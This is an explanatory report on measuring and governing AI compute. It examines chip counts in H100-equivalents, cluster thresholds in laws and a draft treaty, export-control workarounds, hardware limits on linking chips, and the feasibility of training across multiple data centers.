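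The same problem affects global totals. *Data Insights* reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A monitor who relied on the arithmetic figure would have missed much of the increase in how much work finished models could do.

A count in H100-equivalents also hides differences in link speed. Nvidia gave the H800, another chip for China, slower links than the H100 to comply with American rules, but left its arithmetic speed about the same. Each of the roughly 116,000 H800s that China bought therefore counts as one H100-equivalent, even though slower links are a handicap in training.

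Software also matters. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 76% of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, but it reached only about 60% of an H100's performance in tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Blablová and Rahman. The 650,000 Ascend 910Cs that Zakaria counts are equivalent to about 499,000 H100s on the published specifications, but only 390,000 on DeepSeek's result. Developers also complain that Huawei's software is unstable and poorly documented. ByteDance and Tencent say they plan to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training, so the type of chip in a data center may be a better clue to its purpose than the number of H100-equivalents.

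The total can also depend on the number format used in the arithmetic. One of Zakaria's readers pointed to an official Chinese speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s (10¹⁵ operations per second each) at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, but about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that Huawei's newer 950PR chip has 2.8 times the H20's performance, but nobody can verify this because the comparison uses a 4-bit format that the H20 does not support natively.

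### Two countries with the same total

ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two hypothetical countries, each with 2 million H100-equivalents. One has 300,000 of the newest chips, tightly linked in a handful of data centers, while the other reaches the same total mostly with weaker chips. Even when all the chips are identical, how they are arranged can make as much difference as chip quality does in this example.

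Suppose two countries each have 300,000 H100-equivalents. Country A keeps them all at one site, while Country B has 60 unconnected sites with 5,000 each. Both want to repeat Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with each chip again averaging 40% of its peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 300,000 H100-equivalents | 300,000 H100-equivalents |
| Largest site | 300,000 | 5,000 |
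| Useful speed of that site | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Time to finish the run there | 48 days | 7.9 years |

In 48 days, Country B could train 60 separate models with about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, but these would not be equivalent to one large model. If any one of its sites did the full run alone, the model would be many years behind the frontier by the time training finished.

Country B would do much better if it could join its sites. Scher and Thiergart consider a similar case, in which 100,000 H100s are divided among 20 data centers, and suggest that a government determined to break an agreement would readily accept a 30% increase in cost. If joining the 60 sites made training 30% slower, Country B would need about 63 days. The national chip count would then be a good guide to what both countries could do.

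Better training methods also help small sites. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, after two years one of Country B's sites could produce a model as capable as Grok 4 in under 11 months instead of almost eight years. That model would still be behind the frontier, because developers with large clusters would have used the same methods to train more capable models. But Country B's small sites would soon matter for a rule meant to keep a particular ability out of reach.

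A count is better at ruling out a frontier run, because it sets a limit that no arrangement of chips can exceed. Finishing the same run within a year takes

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 31.6 million seconds) ≈ 40,000 chips

A country with fewer than 40,000 H100-equivalents could not train a frontier model even if its chips were perfectly linked. Most countries are probably below that figure, and a monitor could rule them out without inspecting how their chips are connected. The count alone cannot rule out a country with millions of H100-equivalents.

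Real stocks fall somewhere between those of the two imaginary countries. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) compared the largest data centers, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents each, to a world stock of 15.7 million, so no site had as much as 2%. Epoch AI later revised its figure for the site that was largest in December 2025, an Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, to 470,000, or about 2.4% of the 20 million sold by then. By late May 2026, Meta's Prometheus site was the largest, with 760,000. That would be 3.8% of the stock at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of the May stock, which was larger.

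China has far more computing power in total than at any one known site. Tom's Hardware's *Despite US sanctions, China has enough AI processors* reports SemiAnalysis's conclusion that the country had enough AI processors to build the world's most powerful training cluster. But the largest Chinese site in Epoch AI's list, Alibaba's in Zhangbei, has about 130,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Zakaria's estimate for chips inside China. At the speed assumed above, that site would take almost four months to repeat the Grok 4 run. There may be larger sites that Epoch AI has not found. Blablová and Rahman also note that many developers share the supply of Chinese-made chips, which makes it harder for any one of them to assemble a very large cluster.

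### What do the chips do all day?

Most of the chips a frontier developer uses are not being used for a frontier training run at any given time. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its spending on compute in 2024.

| Use | Spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and other research and development | About $4.5 billion | Two-thirds |
| Final training runs for released models | About $0.5 billion | 7% |
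| Inference for users | About $1.8 billion | A quarter |

The overall figures come from investor documents that relied partly on projections, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread some of its research costs over time. The split also measures money rather than computing operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese developers that had published their accounts. Final runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

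Inference takes up an even larger share of compute in newer figures. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. If we assume that final training runs still took about a tenth of the research half, they used about 5% of the company's compute.

A training run that accounts for a small share of a year's spending can still use a very large cluster for a few months. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. OpenAI had access to about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 and 386,000 at the end, so the run probably occupied at least a tenth of its chips and possibly far more. The company's chip total would have been the same with or without the run, but a monitor who looked at where the chips were and how they were linked might have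 noticed it.

Large sites can also be used for many smaller runs. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-scale runs every month.

Totals by owner are even less informative. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own more than 70% of the world's AI compute. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 but owned very few of them. Google owned about 5 million, of which Google DeepMind used perhaps 1.6 million. Much of the rest went to cloud customers and to systems that recommend content or choose advertisements. The five frontier developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the AI compute operating worldwide.

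In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The deal let Anthropic use a cluster as large as Country A's, but it would not have changed a register of owners.

### How complete would a registry have to be?

A registry could replace some of these estimates with records of individual chips. In Scher and Thiergart's version, governments would first declare the chips they already had, and inspectors would visit to count them. New chips would enter the registry at the factory. Cameras could then show that chips had not left their data centers, or servers in known places could check roughly where each chip was by timing its responses to their signals. The second method would need chips that resist tampering. Scher and Thiergart expect it would take two to five years to design such chips and produce enough of them to make up most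 of the world's stock.

The registry would have to be extremely accurate to rule out a hidden frontier run. Repeating Grok 4's training run in a year would take 40,000 chips, which is 0.2% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. If the registry missed 1% of that total, someone could have enough chips for five such runs a year. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million, more than 30 times the number needed for one run.

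Chips made before the registry opened would be untracked, but their share of the world's stock would shrink quickly as the industry grew. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, chips made after the opening would account for 62% of the total after one year and 85% after two. The untracked chips would remain until they wore out or their owners retired them, probably three to six years after they were new. As frontier training runs grew, small gaps in the registry would matter less, but they would remain serious if the rule set a fixed limit on training compute.

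A chip's location does not show what it is being used for, so Scher and Thiergart also propose registries of activity, which would let inspectors check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. A run the size of Grok 4's takes about 350 million chip-hours at the speed assumed above. Country A's chips provide 2.6 billion chip-hours a year, so it would have to account for at least 87% of those hours. A single site in Country B provides only 44 million chip-hours a year, too few for the run even if its owner explained none of them. But if Country B could link its sites for a single run, inspectors would have to treat them as one data center and demand the same 87%.

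## How have laws and treaty proposals defined a large cluster?

Lawmakers and researchers have chosen very different thresholds for rules about large clusters. Some are based on a cluster's speed, links, memory or the space it occupies, while others are based on the number of operations used to train a model, regardless of the hardware.

| Rule or proposal | What it measures | Threshold | H100s needed to reach it |
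|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023–2025) | Speed of linked machines in one data center | 10²⁰ operations per second, with links above 100 gigabits per second | 50,000–100,000 |
| US export definition of a supercomputer (2022) | Speed within a given volume | 100 petaFLOP/s at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, in 41,600 cubic feet | About 1,500 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Operations used to train a model | 10²⁵ FLOP | No fixed number |
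| California's SB 53 (2025) | Operations used to train a model | 10²⁶ operations | No fixed number |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence (2025, amended 2026) | Speed or memory of chips that share a site, a fast link or a job | 16 H100-equivalents, or 1,280 GB of memory | 16 |

### One data center with fast links

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, came closest to defining a frontier training cluster by its configuration. It required anyone with a cluster to report it to the federal government if the machines were in a single data center, were connected by a network running at over 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

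About 100,000 H100s have a combined peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. But the order did not specify a number format. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast, so about 50,000 chips would reach the threshold in that format.

"A single data center" is also open to interpretation. If an American company had a campus like Huawei's at Horinger, with 81,000 H100-equivalents in three buildings, the whole campus would exceed the threshold at 8-bit precision but not at 16-bit. If each building counted as a separate data center, none would reach the threshold even at 8-bit precision.

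The order's minimum link speed probably excluded very few clusters of this size, since the links in large AI clusters are typically about four times as fast. A cloud company that used 100,000 chips only to serve finished models would probably have had to report them too.

Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the order showed such reporting to be workable, although nobody tested how accurate or complete the reports would be if a company wanted to mislead the government. The order may not be enough to show that reporting is workable, since it lasted only fifteen months and few organizations had a cluster that large.

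### Speed within a volume

American export rules define a supercomputer by how much computing power fits into a given space. The definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which restricted sales of advanced chips to China. A system qualifies if it can reach 100 petaFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic meters), the volume of 400 large racks. Exporters need a license for many products if they know a buyer will use them in such a machine in China.

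The definition sets no minimum link speed, so the volume limit acts as a rough substitute for one. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a typical supercomputer has thousands of processor cores in one location with a high-speed interconnect. Computers that work together over the internet across long distances do not count as a supercomputer.

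An H100 peaks at about 67 trillion operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic, so about 1,500 of them are enough to qualify. They would fill only a small part of the 400 racks. Nvidia now fits 72 chips into one cabinet, so the volume limit excludes very little and the definition is almost purely a speed threshold. 64-bit speed is also the wrong measure for AI training, which mostly uses 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. Chip designers can make those faster without improving 64-bit arithmetic.

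The agency asked for comments on whether commercial data centers would increasingly count as supercomputers. One commenter had already warned that a computer in China might be below the threshold when the exporter checked and above it after an upgrade. The agency replied that it would keep adding organizations involved with supercomputers to its public list of restricted buyers, and that it did not expect exporters to get a statement from every computer user in China. The 2022 rule had already tightened restrictions on 28 listed organizations, including seven national supercomputing centers. Listing known operators avoids having to measure their machines, but it does not cover operators that nobody has identified.

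### Counting operations instead

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 set thresholds for training compute and do not define a cluster. The thresholds apply regardless of where the chips were or how they were linked. The EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to publish safety plans, applies from 10²⁶ operations.

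Under both laws, a developer who trains a model across ten sites therefore has the same duties as one who uses a single campus, whereas Executive Order 14110 would not have covered ten sites that were each below its threshold.

But thresholds of this kind don't correspond to anything a monitor can physically observe. If each chip averages 40% of its peak, 1,000 H100s would pass the EU threshold in about 290 days. A site of that size draws little more than one megawatt, far too little to stand out in satellite images. Ansari notes that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on developers' own compute figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

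The EU threshold is also becoming outdated. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly. The law allows updates but has no formula for making them automatically.

### The bandwidth limit of October 2022

The first American controls on AI chips set thresholds for both performance and link speed, and a chip needed a license for export to China only if it met both. The performance score had to be at least 4,800. It was calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles, so 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits would meet the threshold. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the chip also had to be able to exchange at least 600 GB per second with chips other than memory.

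Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links and almost the same speed in AI arithmetic.

| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (GB per second) | Under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 5,000 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | About 5,000 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
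| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | Just under 2,400 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Allowed |

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed interconnect bandwidth from its test for which chips need a license, citing public comments, recent technology and its own analysis of the earlier rule. It had learned that some unrestricted chips could train models nearly as well as the restricted ones. Under the new test, a data-center chip with a score of 4,800 needed a license regardless of its interconnect bandwidth.

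The agency also added a limit on performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip's silicon. The limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to get the same computing power. In one reply in the same document, the agency wrote that it was keeping the bandwidth condition, but the revised control has none. A limit of 150 GB per second remains only in a separate category with much lighter restrictions.

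Nvidia then designed the H20, which has full-speed links but a score just below the new limits. In both cases, Nvidia reduced the property that the rule measured and kept much of what made the chip useful.

In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which it had trained on 2,048 H800s in under two months. The model performed about as well as some leading American models. The bandwidth limit had clearly failed to keep useful training chips out of China, but that failure does not show that links between chips are a poor signal of training.

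The limit mainly affected the links between chips inside one server. It did not restrict the connections between servers, which typically carry only about a quarter as much data as even an H800's links. An inspector at DeepSeek's cluster would therefore still have found 2,048 chips with the fast connections between servers that training needs.

The cut in link speed was also small. An H800's links are a little under half as fast as an H100's, while conventional training can need over a million times as much bandwidth between pods as serving text does. A limit based on that difference would have to be far stricter.

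DeepSeek's engineers showed that training can be adapted to moderately slower links between chips. They avoided tensor parallelism, which needs the fastest links, and limited how many servers each token's data could reach. DeepSeek's figures imply that each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, compared with 400 trillion for Meta's H100s when training Llama 3.1 405B. The slower links cannot explain the whole difference, because the models had different designs. DeepSeek also did much of its arithmetic in 8 bits, which should have made its chips faster than Meta's.

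DeepSeek-V3's training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, on a cluster with about a fiftieth of the speed at which Executive Order 14110 set its cluster threshold. A monitor who looked only for very large clusters or training runs would have missed a model that was close to the frontier in ability.

The United States has since allowed some faster chips back into China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes a policy of licensing sales of the H200, a successor to the H100, and warns that the licensing requirements are hard to audit and enforce once the chips are in China.

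### Building the limit into the hardware

Some researchers propose hardware that limits how many chips can work together. The owner would commit to a configuration, and inspectors would check that it had not changed rather than try to infer its purpose.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. In the first, a fixed set credited to earlier work by Kulp and others, the manufacturer assembles a pod whose chips can communicate quickly with each other but only very slowly with anything outside. Secure hardware checks the connections, and the chips stop working if they detect an unauthorized change, such as an extra chip.

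The second version is an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip can communicate with. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of other chips before exchanging data with them. A regulator can raise the cap for an approved developer or lower it again.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security asked companies for technical proposals in 2023, it described a fixed set, such as a product with up to 256 AI chips that could send or receive no more than 1 GB per second. Chips sold this way could be exempt from the export controls, which would give manufacturers a reason to build them. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* also suggests using fixed sets and bandwidth limits to enforce conditions on exports.

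The agency's figures would make a frontier run very difficult by conventional methods. At 40% of peak throughput, a set of 256 H100s would need about 31 years to do 10²⁶ operations. Combining several sets would not help much, because each would take 13.5 minutes to send a gradient the size of Llama 3.1 405B's through a 1 GB-per-second connection, while Meta completed a whole training step for that model in about six seconds. Serving text would need only about one six-thousandth of the permitted bandwidth.

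However, the same set could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about a year, and a set with chips 2.5 times as fast could do it in five months. Regulators would have to reduce the size of new sets as chips improved, while older sets remained in use. The bandwidth limit might also be too high. If low-communication training cut gradient traffic by a factor of 10,000, a possibility that Scher and Thiergart consider, a 1 GB connection would be more than enough.

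Scher and Thiergart propose pods of about 128 chips with just enough external bandwidth to serve text. They think governments could probably introduce these with minor changes to existing technology, if inspectors had physical access to the chips. Inspectors would not need to see the owner's code, which is a considerable advantage over methods that require them to examine the computation itself.

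Fixed sets would still cause problems for owners. Chips and network equipment in large clusters fail regularly, and a fixed set makes it hard to replace a broken chip without also allowing someone to add an unauthorized one. O'Gara and colleagues do not solve this problem. A company with fixed sets also could not switch its chips from serving users to training a large model. The adjustable cap would allow that switch, but an attacker who gained control of the cap could raise it.

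Enforcing a limit across a whole cluster is also difficult because each switch or server has information only about its own direct connections. Management software can show an operator much more of the network, but it differs between suppliers and may be easy to tamper with. Limits in the network equipment could also interfere with work unrelated to AI.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could encrypt everything they send to each other. A regulator could then control who received the keys, so only approved groups of chips could work together. The H100 can already encrypt data it exchanges with its host computer, and future chips may be able to do the same on their links to other chips. Encryption would also help protect models from theft, so owners would get some benefit in return for the restriction.

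Ansari cites an estimate that governance features built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Until then, a bandwidth limit would depend largely on inspectors checking the equipment.

### A threshold of sixteen chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets a far lower threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, or about two standard servers. A coalition led by the United States and China would register and monitor every cluster above that size to enforce a halt on the development of superhuman AI until developers could proceed safely.

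MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) gives the full definition. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them to work together. Any one of these is enough, whereas a cluster had to meet every condition in Executive Order 14110. Two unconnected servers in one room would count as one cluster, and so would servers in different cities that shared a job over a slow connection.

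The treaty sets the threshold at 25 gigabits per second because that is slower than the links in AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center, so it should not cover ordinary people by accident. The threshold was never meant to separate training from serving, since serving text takes far less bandwidth than that.

The concern behind the treaty was that many small clusters could work together, since sixteen H100s alone would need about 2,500 years to repeat Grok 4's training run. The definition already covered chips used this way, but inspectors who found one small cluster might not be able to prove that it was part of something larger.

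In April 2026, MIRI proposed also covering any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This greatly lowers the limit for chips that combine slow arithmetic with plenty of memory. Sixteen H100-equivalents amount to about 107 H20s by arithmetic speed, but a cluster of more than 13 H20s would exceed the memory limit. For the H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory, the limit falls from 16 chips to nine. MIRI's explanation refers to high-bandwidth memory, while the amended definition refers to accelerator memory, a broader term that might also include the memory in gaming chips.

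MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered chips and require five times as many sites. These figures come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to untested scales. An increase is easy to believe, since each site could hold fewer chips, but the exact multiples are much less certain.

### What layout can show when almost everything counts

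When the threshold is this low, meeting it is almost no evidence that a cluster is training a frontier model. Universities, hospitals and small companies could all have clusters that large. If the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were all in clusters of 16, there would be 1.25 million clusters. The real number would be far lower because large companies own most of the chips, but inspectors would still have to decide which sites to focus on.

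A registered site's size and the links between its chips would help determine how closely to monitor it. A site with 40,000 well-connected H100s could repeat Grok 4's training run in a year, so it would justify permanent monitoring. A site with 20 chips might need only an occasional check that its owner had not added more or connected them to another site. A treaty could therefore set a low threshold for registration and a much higher one for close inspection.

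Layout would be much less useful for finding unregistered clusters. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as 18 American homes, and a satellite could not identify them. Two servers in an office look the same whether they work alone or as part of a network of thousands.

MIRI expects governments to find such networks in other ways. They would locate most existing chips when the treaty began, protect and reward whistleblowers, and inspect suspicious sites. A secret network would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians to maintain them, giving whistleblowers many opportunities to report it. Inspectors would still look for evidence of configuration, but mainly in the connections between sites.

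## Can several large sites work as one training cluster?

Some developers already train a single model across several of their own data centers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organization coordinates chips at several distant sites, from decentralized training, in which many participants contribute chips, usually over the internet, and nobody is in overall control. Multi-site training, in which dedicated fiber connects a developer's large data centers, is a form of distributed training. The two approaches share some techniques, but a monitor can question a company that connects three campuses and photograph its large buildings, while a decentralized run may have no single owner to question and no large buildings to photograph.

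### What companies have done

Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, on groups of TPUs in several data centers. According to Google's paper *Gemini*, each group split the model among its own chips, and the groups exchanged gradients over Google's own network. Google would not tell the trade publication DCD how many locations it had used, according to DCD's *Training Gemini*. Google's later report *Gemini 2.5* describes the same arrangement with groups of 8,960 newer chips. The sites may have been very close together. Epoch AI infers from the likely size of the Gemini 2.5 run that it occupied two to four neighboring buildings drawing around 40 MW in total.

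OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, according to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood. Kryś and colleagues note that the distances between the clusters are not public.

Meta's paper *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building but used more than 100,000 in several buildings for Llama 4. The links between buildings had between a third and an eighth of the capacity needed for full-speed communication. Meta therefore used data parallelism between buildings and kept the forms of parallelism that need more communication inside each building, so only 11.3% of all traffic crossed between buildings.

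The largest recent example is Prometheus, Meta's cluster in New Albany, Ohio, which has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in many linked buildings. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used the cluster's first phase to train the Muse Wonder models. Goodput, roughly the share of a cluster's capacity used productively, was above 85% in pre-training and above 90% in reinforcement learning. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives a capacity of 16 to 48 petabits (10¹⁵ bits) per second between each pair of regions. But Techstrong.it describes the data centers as adjacent, so these figures are probably weak evidence about long-distance links.

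Nvidia has published the clearest test of training across distant sites. It trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs, half of them near Chicago and half about 1,000 km away in Ashburn, Virginia. A signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip. Training ran at over 96% of the speed of the same number of GPUs in one data center, and the share of the chips' peak speed that went into training fell only from 51% to 49%.

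Microsoft wants to do this on a much larger scale. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated fiber network between its two Fairwater sites, each designed for hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* gives the distance between them as about 700 miles (1,100 km). Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, has put the network's bandwidth at up to 400 terabits, presumably per second. Microsoft says the sites can train new models together, but it does not report a frontier run that did so. Mark Russinovich, its chief technology officer for cloud computing, said that nobody had yet really faced the problem of training across regions, because nobody else had reached Microsoft's scale.

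Google made a similar statement of capability in April 2026. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What’s next in Google AI infrastructure*, say that the company's new network can connect 134,000 TPUs in one data center and more than a million across several sites.

The very large runs with published details covered short distances, while the long-distance run with published results used about 3% as many chips as Llama 4. Someone has quite likely done a very large run over a long distance by now, or soon will, but the public evidence for it is indirect.

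### When does distance slow training down?

In Bonato and colleagues' model of training Grok, a delay of 1 millisecond nearly tripled the length of a training step, even though a step usually lasts seconds. A 1,000 km fiber link adds about 5 milliseconds in each direction, because light takes about 5 microseconds to travel each kilometer.

The difference comes from how many times the chips have to wait. Li and colleagues simulated one arrangement in which groups of 1,024 GPUs averaged their gradients in a ring, with 62 exchanges per step. Each exchange passed small pieces of data from GPU to GPU, so the delays added up, and a 1-millisecond link made training much slower. Nvidia's software instead combines the gradients within each data center, exchanges the results once between the two sites, and then distributes the combined result locally. It also sends the data in pieces while the chips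 are still computing, so much of the delay overlaps with computation. An engineer can therefore avoid most of the slowdown from distance, but a program written for a single building may run very slowly over a long link.

When bandwidth between clusters is low, the fastest way to split training across them depends on the model. Li and colleagues trained two small models on H100s while restricting the links between clusters to a sixteenth of full capacity. For an ordinary model with 17 billion parameters, data parallelism between clusters was 28% faster than pipeline parallelism. For a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts, pipeline parallelism was 49% faster, because each extra expert enlarges the gradients that data parallelism sends but not the activations that pipeline parallelism sends. A monitor should therefore not expect the same traffic pattern from all multi-site training.

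These tests used only 64 to 128 GPUs. To test longer distances, Meta built a testbed with up to 500 km of coiled fiber between clusters. The company is preparing for regions more than 200 km apart, where it expects delays of up to several milliseconds.

### China's network of computing centers

In December 2025, China began operating a fiber network that connects computing centers in about 40 cities. English-language reports call it the China Environment for Network Innovation (CENI) or the Future Network Test Facility. Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025) gives its length as 55,000 km. The article also repeats project director Liu Yunjie's claim to the state-run Science and Technology Daily that the linked centers achieve 98% of the efficiency of a single center.

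That figure is not absurd, since Nvidia achieved 96% across two sites, but it means little unless we know the model, the number of chips and the distance between the sites. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), of which Liu is a member, describes CENI more modestly as infrastructure for testing new kinds of network. In its main demonstration, the network carried 72 terabytes of radio telescope data in 1.6 hours over 1,000 km (Tom's Hardware, *China switches on CENI research network with 72TB transfer test across 1000km*).

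The demonstration implies an average rate of

72 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 5,760 seconds = 100 gigabits per second

At that rate, sending one gradient for Llama 3.1 405B would take 65 seconds, about ten times as long as one of Meta's training steps. The network's full capacity may be much higher, but moving a telescope's data does not show that the network can support a frontier training run.

China is also building a national computing network, which a page from the People's Government of Hunan Province describes as a way to schedule tasks across the country's computing resources. A scheduler can do this by sending each job to one center with free chips, without having two centers work on the same job. Both projects are evidence that China is investing in links between its data centers, but not that it has trained a frontier model across them.

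### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* is the most detailed public calculation of how far multi-site training could go. It considers a single developer whose training run needs 10 gigawatts, more than any US power plant can supply. Epoch AI looked for gas power plants in the eastern half of the country that stand idle for much of the year and found 23 that each had between 300 and 800 MW to spare. The developer would build a data center near each plant and connect the data centers in a ring with 4,800 km of fiber.

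Ten gigawatts could power about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. That is roughly 9 million H100-equivalents, or nearly half of all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The GPUs could complete a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times the size of Grok 4's, in 100 days at 30% of their peak speed. Epoch AI supposes that a developer uses them to pre-train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens.

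Every site has a full copy of the model and processes its share of each batch. The sites then have to average their gradients, which lengthens the run. In its analysis, Epoch AI limits this increase to 5%.

| Step | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Process one batch of 1.1 billion tokens | 100 days ÷ 1.8 million batches | 4.8 seconds |
| Limit for synchronization | 5% of 4.8 seconds | 0.24 seconds |
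| Signal travels around the ring | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds | 0.024 seconds |
| Links transmit the gradient | 72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second | 0.19 seconds |
| Actual synchronization | 0.024 + 0.19 | About 0.22 seconds |

Epoch AI's ring sends data in both directions simultaneously, so each direction carries the gradient once instead of the almost two times needed in a one-way ring. The switches at the 23 sites add less than a millisecond of delay in total.

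A link of 6 petabits per second is enormous. It would carry 30 times as much as MAREA, a large cable under the Atlantic. It would also be surprisingly cheap compared with the rest of the project:

4,800 km × ($53,000 for digging + $6,700 for fiber) ≈ $290 million

23 sites × about 240 switches × about $21,600 ≈ $120 million

The total of $410 million is less than 1% of the $90 billion that Epoch AI estimates for building the data centers, which excludes $150 billion for the chips. Epoch AI's list of costs does not price optical transceivers separately. These devices turn electrical signals into light and back, and the ring would need about 345,000 of them at 800 gigabits per second each. If we assume they cost $10,000 each, they would add about $3.5 billion, bringing the network to a little over 4% of construction costs. That is far more than Epoch AI's figure, but still not enough to stop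 anyone who can afford the data centers.

Batch size matters much more. Epoch AI chose a batch size of 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating research on how large a batch can be before a further increase stops helping much. DeepSeek-V3's largest batches had 63 million tokens. If the imaginary model also needed batches that small, the chips would finish each one in 0.27 seconds, and a 0.22-second synchronization would make the run up to 80% longer. The developer would then need many more fibers or need to overlap most of the communication with computation.

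Other assumptions are cautious. Epoch AI counts the full synchronization time as a delay, although some of it could overlap with computation. It also treats the whole run as pre-training, whereas a real developer would probably spend much of that compute on reinforcement learning and on generating training data, which are easier to spread across sites. However, Epoch AI doubts that these particular power plants would be available. The scenario is good evidence that neither the speed of light nor the cost of fiber prevents a frontier run across large sites, but weaker evidence that the run would go smoothly, because no published test comes close to 23 sites or millions of chips.

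### Why companies still prefer a single campus

Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to spread out only when they have no other choice. One reason is reliability. A fault in one server can stop a whole job, and Prometheus was interrupted about once every 47,000 GPU-hours while it trained Muse Wonder. At that rate, a job with 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 28 minutes. Long links add things that can fail. Li and colleagues report that Meta loses more than 20 times as much data in transit between regions as inside a building.

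Engineers also have to write more complicated software to schedule the work, save its progress and synchronize the sites. The company has to find skilled workers in many places and get permits from many governments, including permission to lay fiber across state lines.

A single campus is also a safer choice if training methods change. Any method that works across distant sites will work on one campus, but the reverse is not true. If researchers discover a better method that needs constant communication, the owner of 23 scattered sites may not be able to use it. Microsoft tries to keep chips close together even within a site. Its Fairwater data centers have two stories so that the cables between racks can be shorter, according to *Infinite scale* (2025).

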